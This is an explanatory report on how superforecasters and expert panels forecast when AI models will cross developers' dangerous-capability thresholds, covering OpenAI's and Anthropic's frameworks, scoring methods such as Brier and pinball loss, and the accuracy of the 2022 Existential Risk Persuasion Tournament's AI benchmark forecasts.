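# Forecasting when AI systems will cross capability thresholds: what superforecasters and expert panels have predicted, and how accurate they were

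## Capability thresholds and how forecasts of them are made and scored

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies on the most serious dangers those models could pose. Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the company says stronger safeguards are required. Since 2022, researchers have asked panels of skilled forecasters and subject specialists when AI systems will reach these levels, or closely related test scores and measured effects. The forecasts are meant to give companies a rough idea of when a threshold is coming so that they can have safeguards ready.

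*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the twelve describe thresholds and check models against them with dangerous capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm. Anthropic calls this arrangement if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of biological ability, for example, the company brings in stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model.

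### One threshold in biology, one in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then protect the model to a stated security standard and have strong safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, which covers significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's planned protections include classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs), access controls and rewards for people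 who report ways around the safeguards.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 table of thresholds does not include cybersecurity, so forecasters cannot sensibly be asked the same question about both companies.

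Tests alone cannot determine what counts as "meaningful" or "reasonably hardened". OpenAI runs automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs those scores together with other evidence, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or laboratory studies, and can ask for more. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Forecasting a crossing therefore partly means forecasting how a committee will interpret the evidence.

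OpenAI still uses the levels in its April 2025 framework. In May 2026, it described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the company rated a specialised hacking model Critical in November, up from High for its predecessor.

### Why a developer wants warning

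Scores can rise faster than a company can build safeguards. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports scores from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Under its framework, it starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal decision.

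Short notice that a model may cross a threshold can delay research, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development, and then required its strictest security for all work on the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published eleven days later, reported that a significant number of research workloads remained paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met the standard. A separate security incident that summer had already led to some of the pauses, so the threshold does not account for all of the delay.

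Developers can get advance notice from tests as well as forecasts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels, and an earlier version describes how the company would run "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that signals when a model may be approaching one of those levels. In the original version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a level before the protections were ready, it would pause further deployment or development or add further protocols. These evaluations require a model to test, whereas a forecast can cover a model that nobody has trained yet and so could give developers months of extra notice.

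Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin to cover models scaled up beyond the one tested. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions across that margin and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal at the time but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

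### Superforecasters and domain experts

"Superforecaster" is a trademark of Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. As METR explains in a pilot study of AI forecasts, the term covers people who finished in the top 2% of the IARPA ACE tournament in one of its four years, or who achieved high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting site. IARPA is a research agency of the US intelligence community. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions, and organisers score them against the outcomes. The ACE questions concerned elections, conflicts, treaties and economic indicators, and most closed within a year.

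That record is real evidence of skill at forecasting geopolitics a few months ahead. Things mostly stay as they are over that period, so a forecaster who starts from the status quo and moves away from it reluctantly will do well. The same habit leads to large errors when a test score can nearly triple in three months. Forecasters also can't learn from quick feedback on five-year AI forecasts, as they can with elections. And a place in the top 2% in a single year owes something to luck, so some of the people selected will turn out less exceptional later, whatever the subject.

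Superforecasters' skill may still transfer to some questions about AI. Whether a company will make an announcement, or how many beginners will finish a hard task in eight weeks, depends on people and institutions, so these questions look more like the ones superforecasters were good at. Their advantage may therefore vary with the kind of question, which is a reason not to pool their results into a single figure.

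Domain experts are chosen because they know the subject, and nobody has checked their forecasting record. The term can be used broadly. METR's pilot had eight experts, recruited for technical research experience in machine learning or for experience of forecasting AI progress. One held a doctorate in computer science, one held a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, and kept the two expert groups separate. That seems wise, since a virologist knows how often a procedure fails in a beginner's hands but may have little idea what a chatbot can contribute. METR's partner in the pilot, the Forecasting Research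 Institute (a nonprofit that studies forecasting), also compared participants by their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. This gives some check on whether the things a person considers 20% likely turn out to be true about 20% of the time.

### Three kinds of question

The question "When will AI cross the threshold?" is too vague to score, so organisers replace it with one of three kinds of question whose answer a third party can check.

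A benchmark question is about the score a model will reach on a fixed test. For example, one could ask whether an AI agent will score at least 1.4 by the end of 2027 on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning research tasks. METR used that score in its pilot as a level above human performance. Such questions are easy to settle, but even a correct forecast can tell a safety team very little about when a model will cross its danger threshold. One participant in the pilot remarked that RE-Bench captured novelty and open-ended planning poorly. Another expected developers to train towards the test, perhaps unintentionally, so that scores would rise without the broader ability.

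A declaration question is about whether a developer will announce that a model has reached a risk level. One example is "Will OpenAI declare a model Critical in cybersecurity by the end of 2026?" The answer is yes, because OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). This kind of question is the closest to what triggers the safeguards, but it does not measure the ability itself. The date of a declaration also depends on the company, since a cautious one may declare early on thin evidence and a hurried one may declare late despite good evidence. Even a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly could therefore get the date wrong.

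The definitions behind these questions also change. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium" from its framework. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity, and in May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company had already said in February that it was getting harder to rule out that the research threshold had been crossed, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

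*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November stock-market filing in which Anthropic declared the research threshold met. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A forecast that "Anthropic will declare the threshold met by December" would therefore be correct, while a forecast that "Anthropic will declare that a released model meets it" would still be unresolved.

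An effect question is about what people will achieve with AI help in a measured trial. Parry and colleagues asked what percentage of novices would complete three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks, some with the internet alone and some with the internet and AI models. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial and randomly assigned 153 participants to the two conditions. Of the three kinds of question, this one is closest to the wording of the biology thresholds, which are about help to novices. But the tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus, are only proxies for making a weapon. OpenAI also measures help against the tools of 2021, while the trial's comparison group had the internet of 2025. Trials are slow too. They test the models available when they began, and developers have usually released newer ones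 by the time the results come out.

### From question to panel forecast

Organisers start by setting resolution criteria, the written rules for judging a question's outcome. An invented example of a declaration question is "Will OpenAI announce by 31 December 2027 that one of its models has reached Critical in biology and chemistry?" The organisers have to specify which documents count as an announcement, whether a statement that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the level is enough, what happens if the company renames its levels, and who settles disputes. If they leave any of this out, two forecasters with the same beliefs may give different probabilities because they interpret the question differently.

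Forecasters can interpret a question differently even when it is carefully worded. To find out whether AI progress would speed up threefold, METR and its partner asked for the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines the effects of bigger computers and better algorithms. Its growth between an old model and a new one is the factor by which a team would have had to increase its computing power to match the new model with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. Since no single test can compare models so far apart, a hypothetical panel of experts would judge their relative economic value. Despite these definitions, METR saw signs in the written answers that participants had understood the concepts differently.

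Once the questions are settled, the organisers recruit a panel and collect a first round of forecasts, which each forecaster makes alone. They ask for reasons as well as numbers. METR could tell from the reasons that people had read its question in different ways, and reasons also let later readers distinguish forecasters who knew something from those who guessed. Some forecasts are conditional, meaning that the forecaster gives a probability assuming that another stated event has happened, such as an AI system outperforming researchers on month-long projects. Organisers can score these forecasts only if the assumed event happens.

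Next the organisers show participants one another's forecasts and reasons, usually without names, and invite them to revise their own. A forecaster may learn a fact she had missed or find that she misread the question. She may also move towards the group's view simply because others hold it. Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel again after three months, and 65 of the 77 members responded. By then they had seen both the others' forecasts and the results of the trial, and their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak were noticeably closer together. Because they received both kinds of information before responding, we can't tell how much each contributed, and a panel can agree on a wrong number.

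Organisers commonly combine forecasts by taking the median, which is the middle value when the answers are put in order. If five people give 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 24.4%. One extreme answer moves the mean a lot but not the median, which protects the panel's forecast against a typing error or a misunderstanding. However, the median also discounts the view of the person at 90%, who may be the only one to have noticed what is coming. In small groups the median can also be unstable. If the forecaster at 2% drops out, it rises from 10% to 12.5%. METR cautions that some of its own summary figures are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

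When the closing date arrives, someone applies the resolution criteria and records the outcome. Then the organisers can score.

### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no question the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score for a set of questions is the average across all questions.

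The square is there to make honesty pay. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't control it. The first term is zero only when she states what she believes, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating her confidence.

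A single score is weak evidence of skill. If events have a true probability of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% will average 0.09 in the long run, and one who says 30% will average 0.13. But one time in ten the event happens, and then the better forecaster scores worse, 0.81 against 0.49. Measuring skill therefore takes many questions, and they need to be reasonably independent. Ten questions about ten AI benchmarks may all depend on whether one general trend continues, which would make them closer to one test than to ten.

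### Scoring a quantity

Benchmark scores and success rates are quantities, and for these organisers often ask for quantiles. A forecaster's 10th percentile is a value she thinks the result has a 10% chance of falling below; her 50th percentile is her median. The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, compares a stated value *x* for the quantile *τ* with the actual result *y*:

loss = *τ*(*y* − *x*) if *y* is at or above *x*

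loss = (1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) if *y* is below *x*

For a 90th-percentile forecast, the penalty is 0.9 for each point the result lands above the stated value and 0.1 for each point it lands below. These weights match the forecaster's judgment that the result had a 90% chance of staying below that value.

Suppose three people forecast the best score on a test marked out of 100. Each gives a median of 55, and the best score is 70.

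| Forecaster | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Loss at each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40, 55, 75 | 3.0, 7.5, 0.5 | 3.67 |
| Ben | 50, 55, 60 | 2.0, 7.5, 9.0 | 6.17 |
| Cleo | 5, 55, 100 | 6.5, 7.5, 3.0 | 5.67 |

Ben was overconfident and receives a penalty at the top of his range. Cleo's range contained the result, but she receives a penalty because it was so wide that it would have contained nearly any result. Comparing only the medians would have given a three-way tie. Parry and colleagues used s-scores, a measure from the same family, to rank their participants over twelve questions with known outcomes.

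### Turning a date into yes-or-no questions

Many forecasters give a date for a threshold, such as "I expect it in 2029." This is hard to score because the date could be the forecaster's single most likely year or her median, and readers cannot tell whether she would be surprised if it happened in 2027. Forecasters can instead give the probability that a model will have crossed the threshold by each of several dates. These probabilities can only stay level or rise as the dates get later, and each can be scored as an ordinary yes-or-no forecast. The following invented forecasts are for a threshold that a model then crosses in March 2029.

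| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027? | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| By the end of 2028? | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| By the end of 2029? | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| By the end of 2031? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The average is just under 0.10. All four rows depend on the same event, so they are not four separate tests of the forecaster. Fixed cut-offs allow scoring to start early. By January 2029 two rows have closed, although no crossing has yet taken place. Fixed cut-offs also avoid a bias by counting thresholds that no model has reached. If organisers scored only the thresholds that models had crossed, early crossings would be overrepresented, and people who had predicted late dates would look worse than they deserved.

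Resolution criteria matter more when a question has a cut-off date. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and designated the model Critical on 1 September. Suppose a forecaster had put 30% on "Critical in cybersecurity by 31 August 2026". If the criteria required a formal designation, the answer is no and she scores 0.09. If "cannot rule out" was enough, the answer is yes and she scores 0.49.

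## How AI laboratories have used forecasts of their own thresholds

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial form would affect concrete indicators of "acceleration risk". The *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's tests and safety measures, explains the company's concern that the launch could set off a race in which developers lowered their safety standards and powerful systems arrived sooner. OpenAI did not ask the forecasters when a model would become dangerous. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration risk, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI reported no probabilities and called its approach experimental.

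Nobody can score most of those predictions, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 under only one plan and what would have happened under the others is unknown. Forecasts about thresholds are easier to score, because eventually either a company declares that a threshold has been crossed or the forecast date passes.

### Forecasting in OpenAI's first framework

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made forecasting a regular duty of the company's Preparedness team, to gain "lead times on safety and security measures". The team was to study how dangerous capabilities grow as models are scaled up, watch for misuse, and turn what it learned into an internal "preparedness roadmap".

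Every month the team would report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, and include a forecast of any change in risk levels. The advisory group would judge the evidence, and its chair would send leadership a draft of the next steps. Leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. If a risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a faster review.

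The rules in OpenAI's framework applied if a model reached a High or Critical level of risk before safeguards, or if the company "forecasted" that it would. For a High model, OpenAI had to strengthen its security by the time the model reached that level, and it could not deploy the model until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to Medium. For a Critical model, it could not continue development without safeguards that would reduce the risk to High.

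OpenAI included an invented scenario to illustrate the process. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting its models. It updates its scaling estimates and, using only those estimates and no outside panel, projects that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The team reports this and asks for a fast-track review. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, so OpenAI tightens its security against the new kinds of thieves the model would attract and stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards. The team then tests the model monthly, with and without safeguards, and an outside auditor checks the result before development goes further.

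The framework did not specify how sure the team had to be, so it is unclear whether a 10% chance within a month or a 60% chance within two years would count as a forecast that a model will reach High. The six-month horizon appears only in the scenario.

OpenAI also changed what the levels meant when it replaced the framework in April 2025. One route to Critical in cybersecurity had required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", whereas the newer wording requires this for many well-defended real systems. Someone who predicted in 2024 that OpenAI would declare a Critical cyber model by the end of 2026 would have been right, but under a definition that was partly easier to meet than the one they had read. Persuasion had its own four levels in 2023 but is not among the three fields of the 2025 version, so a similar prediction about persuasion could not be scored.

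### The Deep Research warning and its outcome

Deep research is an OpenAI product that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, using an early version of the o3 model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025, rated it Medium in biology. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would raise their rating to High. OpenAI expected rapid progress to continue and models to cross the threshold "in the near future", but gave neither a date nor a probability.

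The tests gave conflicting results. One had 350 questions, written by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, about virology experiments that had gone wrong. A version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62%, which was 21 percentage points more than the older GPT-4o. Humans averaged about 40%. But on 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, the best deep research score was 28%, while the median among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. The threshold would have seemed very close based on the first test, but could have seemed another year away based on the second.

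On 18 June, OpenAI repeated the warning in firmer terms, saying in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Executives still gave no exact timeframe, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said they expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level.

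By then OpenAI had early versions of its safeguards running on o3, which it judged to be below the threshold. It trained models to withhold step-by-step laboratory instructions from the general public, and it ran monitors that blocked suspicious answers and could send them to human reviewers. Starting early let the company improve the software and fix problems in the review process before it needed them for a model rated High. It also paired biologists with people skilled at breaking into AI systems, since few testers could do both jobs.

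On 17 July, 142 days after the first warning and 29 days after the second, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with control of a web browser. The company treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

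The new test results do little to explain why the crossing came in July. On the 350 virology questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. On the protocol questions, it had the best score of the models but remained below the median scientist. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions, one point above the median scientist, but lowered that figure after doing more to remove contamination (questions whose answers a model can find instead of working out).

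SecureBio did find an improvement on questions that required a thorough search of the literature. The agent correctly answered four of ten such questions that o3 usually got wrong, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts use the agent for three to five hours each. They thought it could help people a great deal, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced person back by months.

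OpenAI justified the decision by arguing that earlier models were already very close to the threshold and that small improvements can together push a model over it. This is a sensible safety policy, since waiting for proof could mean waiting until someone had misused a model, but it makes the forecast harder to assess.

The February warning correctly predicted what OpenAI would declare. Its score depends on what "in the near future" meant. The probabilities below are invented numerical interpretations of that phrase.

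| Possible meaning | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of a declaration by 25 May | No | 0.36 |
| 60% chance of a declaration by 25 August | Yes | 0.16 |
| 90% chance of a declaration by 25 August | Yes | 0.01 |

Unlike outside forecasters, OpenAI knew what it was training and roughly when it hoped to release it, and it also made the decision that determined whether its forecast was correct. The warning influenced that decision, because once the company had said that its models were on the cusp, a modest improvement was enough for it to treat the next one as having crossed the threshold. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can predict capabilities, although it shows that the company could give honest notice of its own future decisions.

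It is still unclear whether the warning correctly predicted the agent's ability, because OpenAI did not claim in July that the agent had been shown to help novices that much. OpenAI later used the same cautious wording for GPT-5.5 and for a model aimed at biologists, again saying in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* that it was "treating" the launch as High.

The warning still had practical value. OpenAI said in February that it was investing more in safeguards because it expected to cross a threshold, and it had safeguards ready to switch on when it made the declaration. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that work it would have done without the forecast.

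### Expectations inside Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's first policy also depended on looking ahead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains that the policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, and to keep that commitment it needed some idea of how far away the next level was.

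An earlier version of the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under the lighter ASL-2 standard if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The sixfold scaling buffer was one attempt to quantify this distance. In May 2025, two months before OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent, Anthropic activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now publishes Risk Reports on its models and a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

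One threshold in the same policy includes a forecast. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that AI itself has plausibly caused. The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help.

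In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so a year at double the rate has to bring a gain of about 81-fold, not 18-fold.

The words "or expect" mean that Anthropic can meet this threshold by changing its forecast, without any new test result. Its November declaration fits this wording, because it relied partly on what Anthropic expected of future models. Outsiders trying to predict such a declaration therefore have to predict Anthropic's own forecasts.

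### When to start preparing

None of these documents gives a probability at which work on safeguards should begin. A laboratory could apply the cost-loss model, a simple rule meteorologists use for decisions of this kind, such as whether to salt a road when there may be frost.

Let *C* be the cost of preparing early, *L* the loss if a model crosses the threshold while the laboratory is unprepared, and *p* the probability of a crossing within the time that preparation takes. A laboratory that starts now pays *C*. One that waits has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. It should start when

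*pL* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*

A hypothetical laboratory needs nine months to build its safeguards. Its forecasters see a 20% chance of crossing the threshold in that time, and their median forecast for the crossing is 18 months away. Preparing early costs $1 million and being unprepared costs $10 million, so *C*/*L* is 0.1. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million, which is more than the $1 million cost of preparing. The laboratory should therefore start now.

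The laboratory can't safely wait nine months to start, even though the median forecast puts the crossing 18 months away and the work takes nine. The median is the date by which the forecasters think a crossing is as likely as not, so if the laboratory starts in nine months and finishes on schedule, it has an even chance of finishing too late.

The rule is simplified because it assumes that starting now prevents the whole loss. If a model crossed the threshold in month four, the safeguards would be less than half built. A more careful comparison would include when each plan would be complete.

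| Start | Safeguards ready | Chance of a crossing before then |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 9 | 20% |
| Month 9 | Month 18 | 50% |

Starting now lowers the chance of being caught unprepared by 30 percentage points, which is worth $3 million on average, so the answer is the same. But the two calculations can give different answers. If preparing early cost $2.5 million, a laboratory using the simple rule would wait, since $2 million is less than $2.5 million, while one using the fuller comparison would still start. Even a laboratory that starts today has a 20% chance of being late. It would have been better off starting earlier, and it needs a plan for being late, such as holding back the model.

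For this decision, a forecast has to be accurate near the ratio *C*/*L*, here 10%, and errors elsewhere matter much less. Suppose a panel says 20% when the right probability is 60%. The laboratory still starts work, because 20% is above 10%. If the panel instead says 5% when the right probability is 20%, the laboratory mistakenly waits. Yet the first error adds (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the expected Brier score, while the harmful second error adds only (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.0225. A panel that leans towards the status quo is most likely to make the second kind of error, by giving too low a probability to an early crossing.

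By the same reasoning, OpenAI's vague wording in February 2025 may have been good enough for its own purposes. If being caught unprepared is much worse than preparing early, a company only needs to know that it is "on the cusp" of a threshold.

The hardest part is deciding what to include in *L*. A company that keeps its promise to hold back an unprotected model loses time and revenue. OpenAI's paused research in August 2026 gives some idea of how much. If the company releases the model anyway, or someone steals it, much of the loss falls on the public. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore use a higher ratio and start later than the public would want. But if *L* includes a pandemic, the ratio becomes so small that almost any forecast would justify starting immediately. Forecasts then mainly help the company decide which safeguards to build first.

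### What the companies publish

OpenAI publishes its warnings in words rather than numbers. Under its 2023 framework, the monthly forecasts were to go to the advisory group, leadership and the board. OpenAI also promised to make reports visible to other staff, with some redactions, but made no similar promise to the public.

Anthropic shares its full safety roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it redacts the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences.

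Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in a March 2024 forum post that Google DeepMind had hired eight superforecasters, notably to predict when models would cross some of its evaluation thresholds. This report does not examine their forecasts.

Companies have understandable reasons to keep their forecasts private. Publishing a probability for each quarter would give competitors clues about a company's release schedule, and critics could fault the company if the forecast turned out wrong. Outside researchers publish their forecasts more readily, and participants in one survey gave probabilities for OpenAI's own risk levels.

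Organizations other than AI companies also need time to prepare. In the Deep Research card, OpenAI encouraged broader preparation for AI that makes biological threats easier to create, for example through better physical security for the materials involved. A supplier of those materials would have to pay for changes to how it stores and sells them. If those changes take a year, the supplier has to know whether "the near future" means five months or three years.

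## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its AI benchmark questions

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. FRI published the forecasts and later scored them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how accurate the forecasts were.

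OpenAI did not publish its first capability thresholds until December 2023, and the AI questions that FRI has scored are about test scores and similar signs of progress. The results show how well a panel judged the speed of AI progress two or three years ahead, but not whether it would have predicted a company's declaration that its model had crossed a threshold.

### How the tournament worked

FRI recruited 169 people. Its accuracy report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. Nine AI experts forecast when advanced AI would arrive, and five answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

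Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

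FRI gave prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written explanations. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that teams would write explanations to change other people's views "in the right direction". Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for long-run questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives a forecaster little reason to report something that only she has noticed. The questions about AI benchmark scores closed soon enough for FRI to compare the forecasts with real outcomes.

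Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce agreement. The two groups mostly did not reach agreement, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

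Superforecasters moved closer to agreement on the date of advanced AI. The standard deviation of their median estimates fell by 38% during the tournament, while among AI experts it rose by 35%. These numbers don't show whether the superforecasters had learned from each other or simply deferred.

### Four AI results

AI systems did better than most participants expected on three tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The tests were MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and solved every problem except the last, as Willison reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep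 Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

FRI reports the probability each group had assigned to what happened. For the three tests, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the probability of any exact score is tiny.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
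| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH does not by itself show poor forecasting, because one result in ten should land in the top tenth of a good forecaster's range. Their 2.3% for the Olympiad is harder to excuse, with a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. The experts' 8.6% scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

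The two Brier scores are close, but the gap between the probabilities could have changed a decision. If Olympiad gold had been a danger threshold, a laboratory that prepared for any threshold with more than a 5% chance of being crossed would have started preparing if it relied on the experts' forecast, but not if it relied on the superforecasters'.

The experts gave a higher probability to all four outcomes, but this is weaker evidence of greater skill than it looks. If the outcomes had been independent, we could multiply the probabilities. The superforecasters' chance of all four would be

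0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

and the experts' would be

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002

The experts' figure is about 65 times higher, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI progress better if the four outcomes were independent. But all four depended on how quickly AI models improved after 2022. In the extreme case, where fast progress brings all four and slow progress brings none, the four questions amount to one, and the experts' figure is only two to four times higher. If you initially thought superforecasters were twice as likely to be the better judges, a factor of three would make you favour the experts by only three to two. The group of AI experts was also small, so a few different recruits could have changed its figures.

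### Evidence from an earlier experiment

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had been collecting forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores since 2021. His first panel, on the forecasting platform Hypermind, predicted a MATH score of 12.7% for mid-2022. The actual score was 50.3%, achieved by Minerva, a Google language model trained for mathematics. The previous record was about 7%.

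Minerva appeared just as the tournament was collecting its first forecasts. Steinhardt, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), found that superforecasters initially saw only a 5% chance that the record would exceed 55% in 2024, a few points above the record Minerva had already set. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. Steinhardt thinks they may have run short of time at first, and that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

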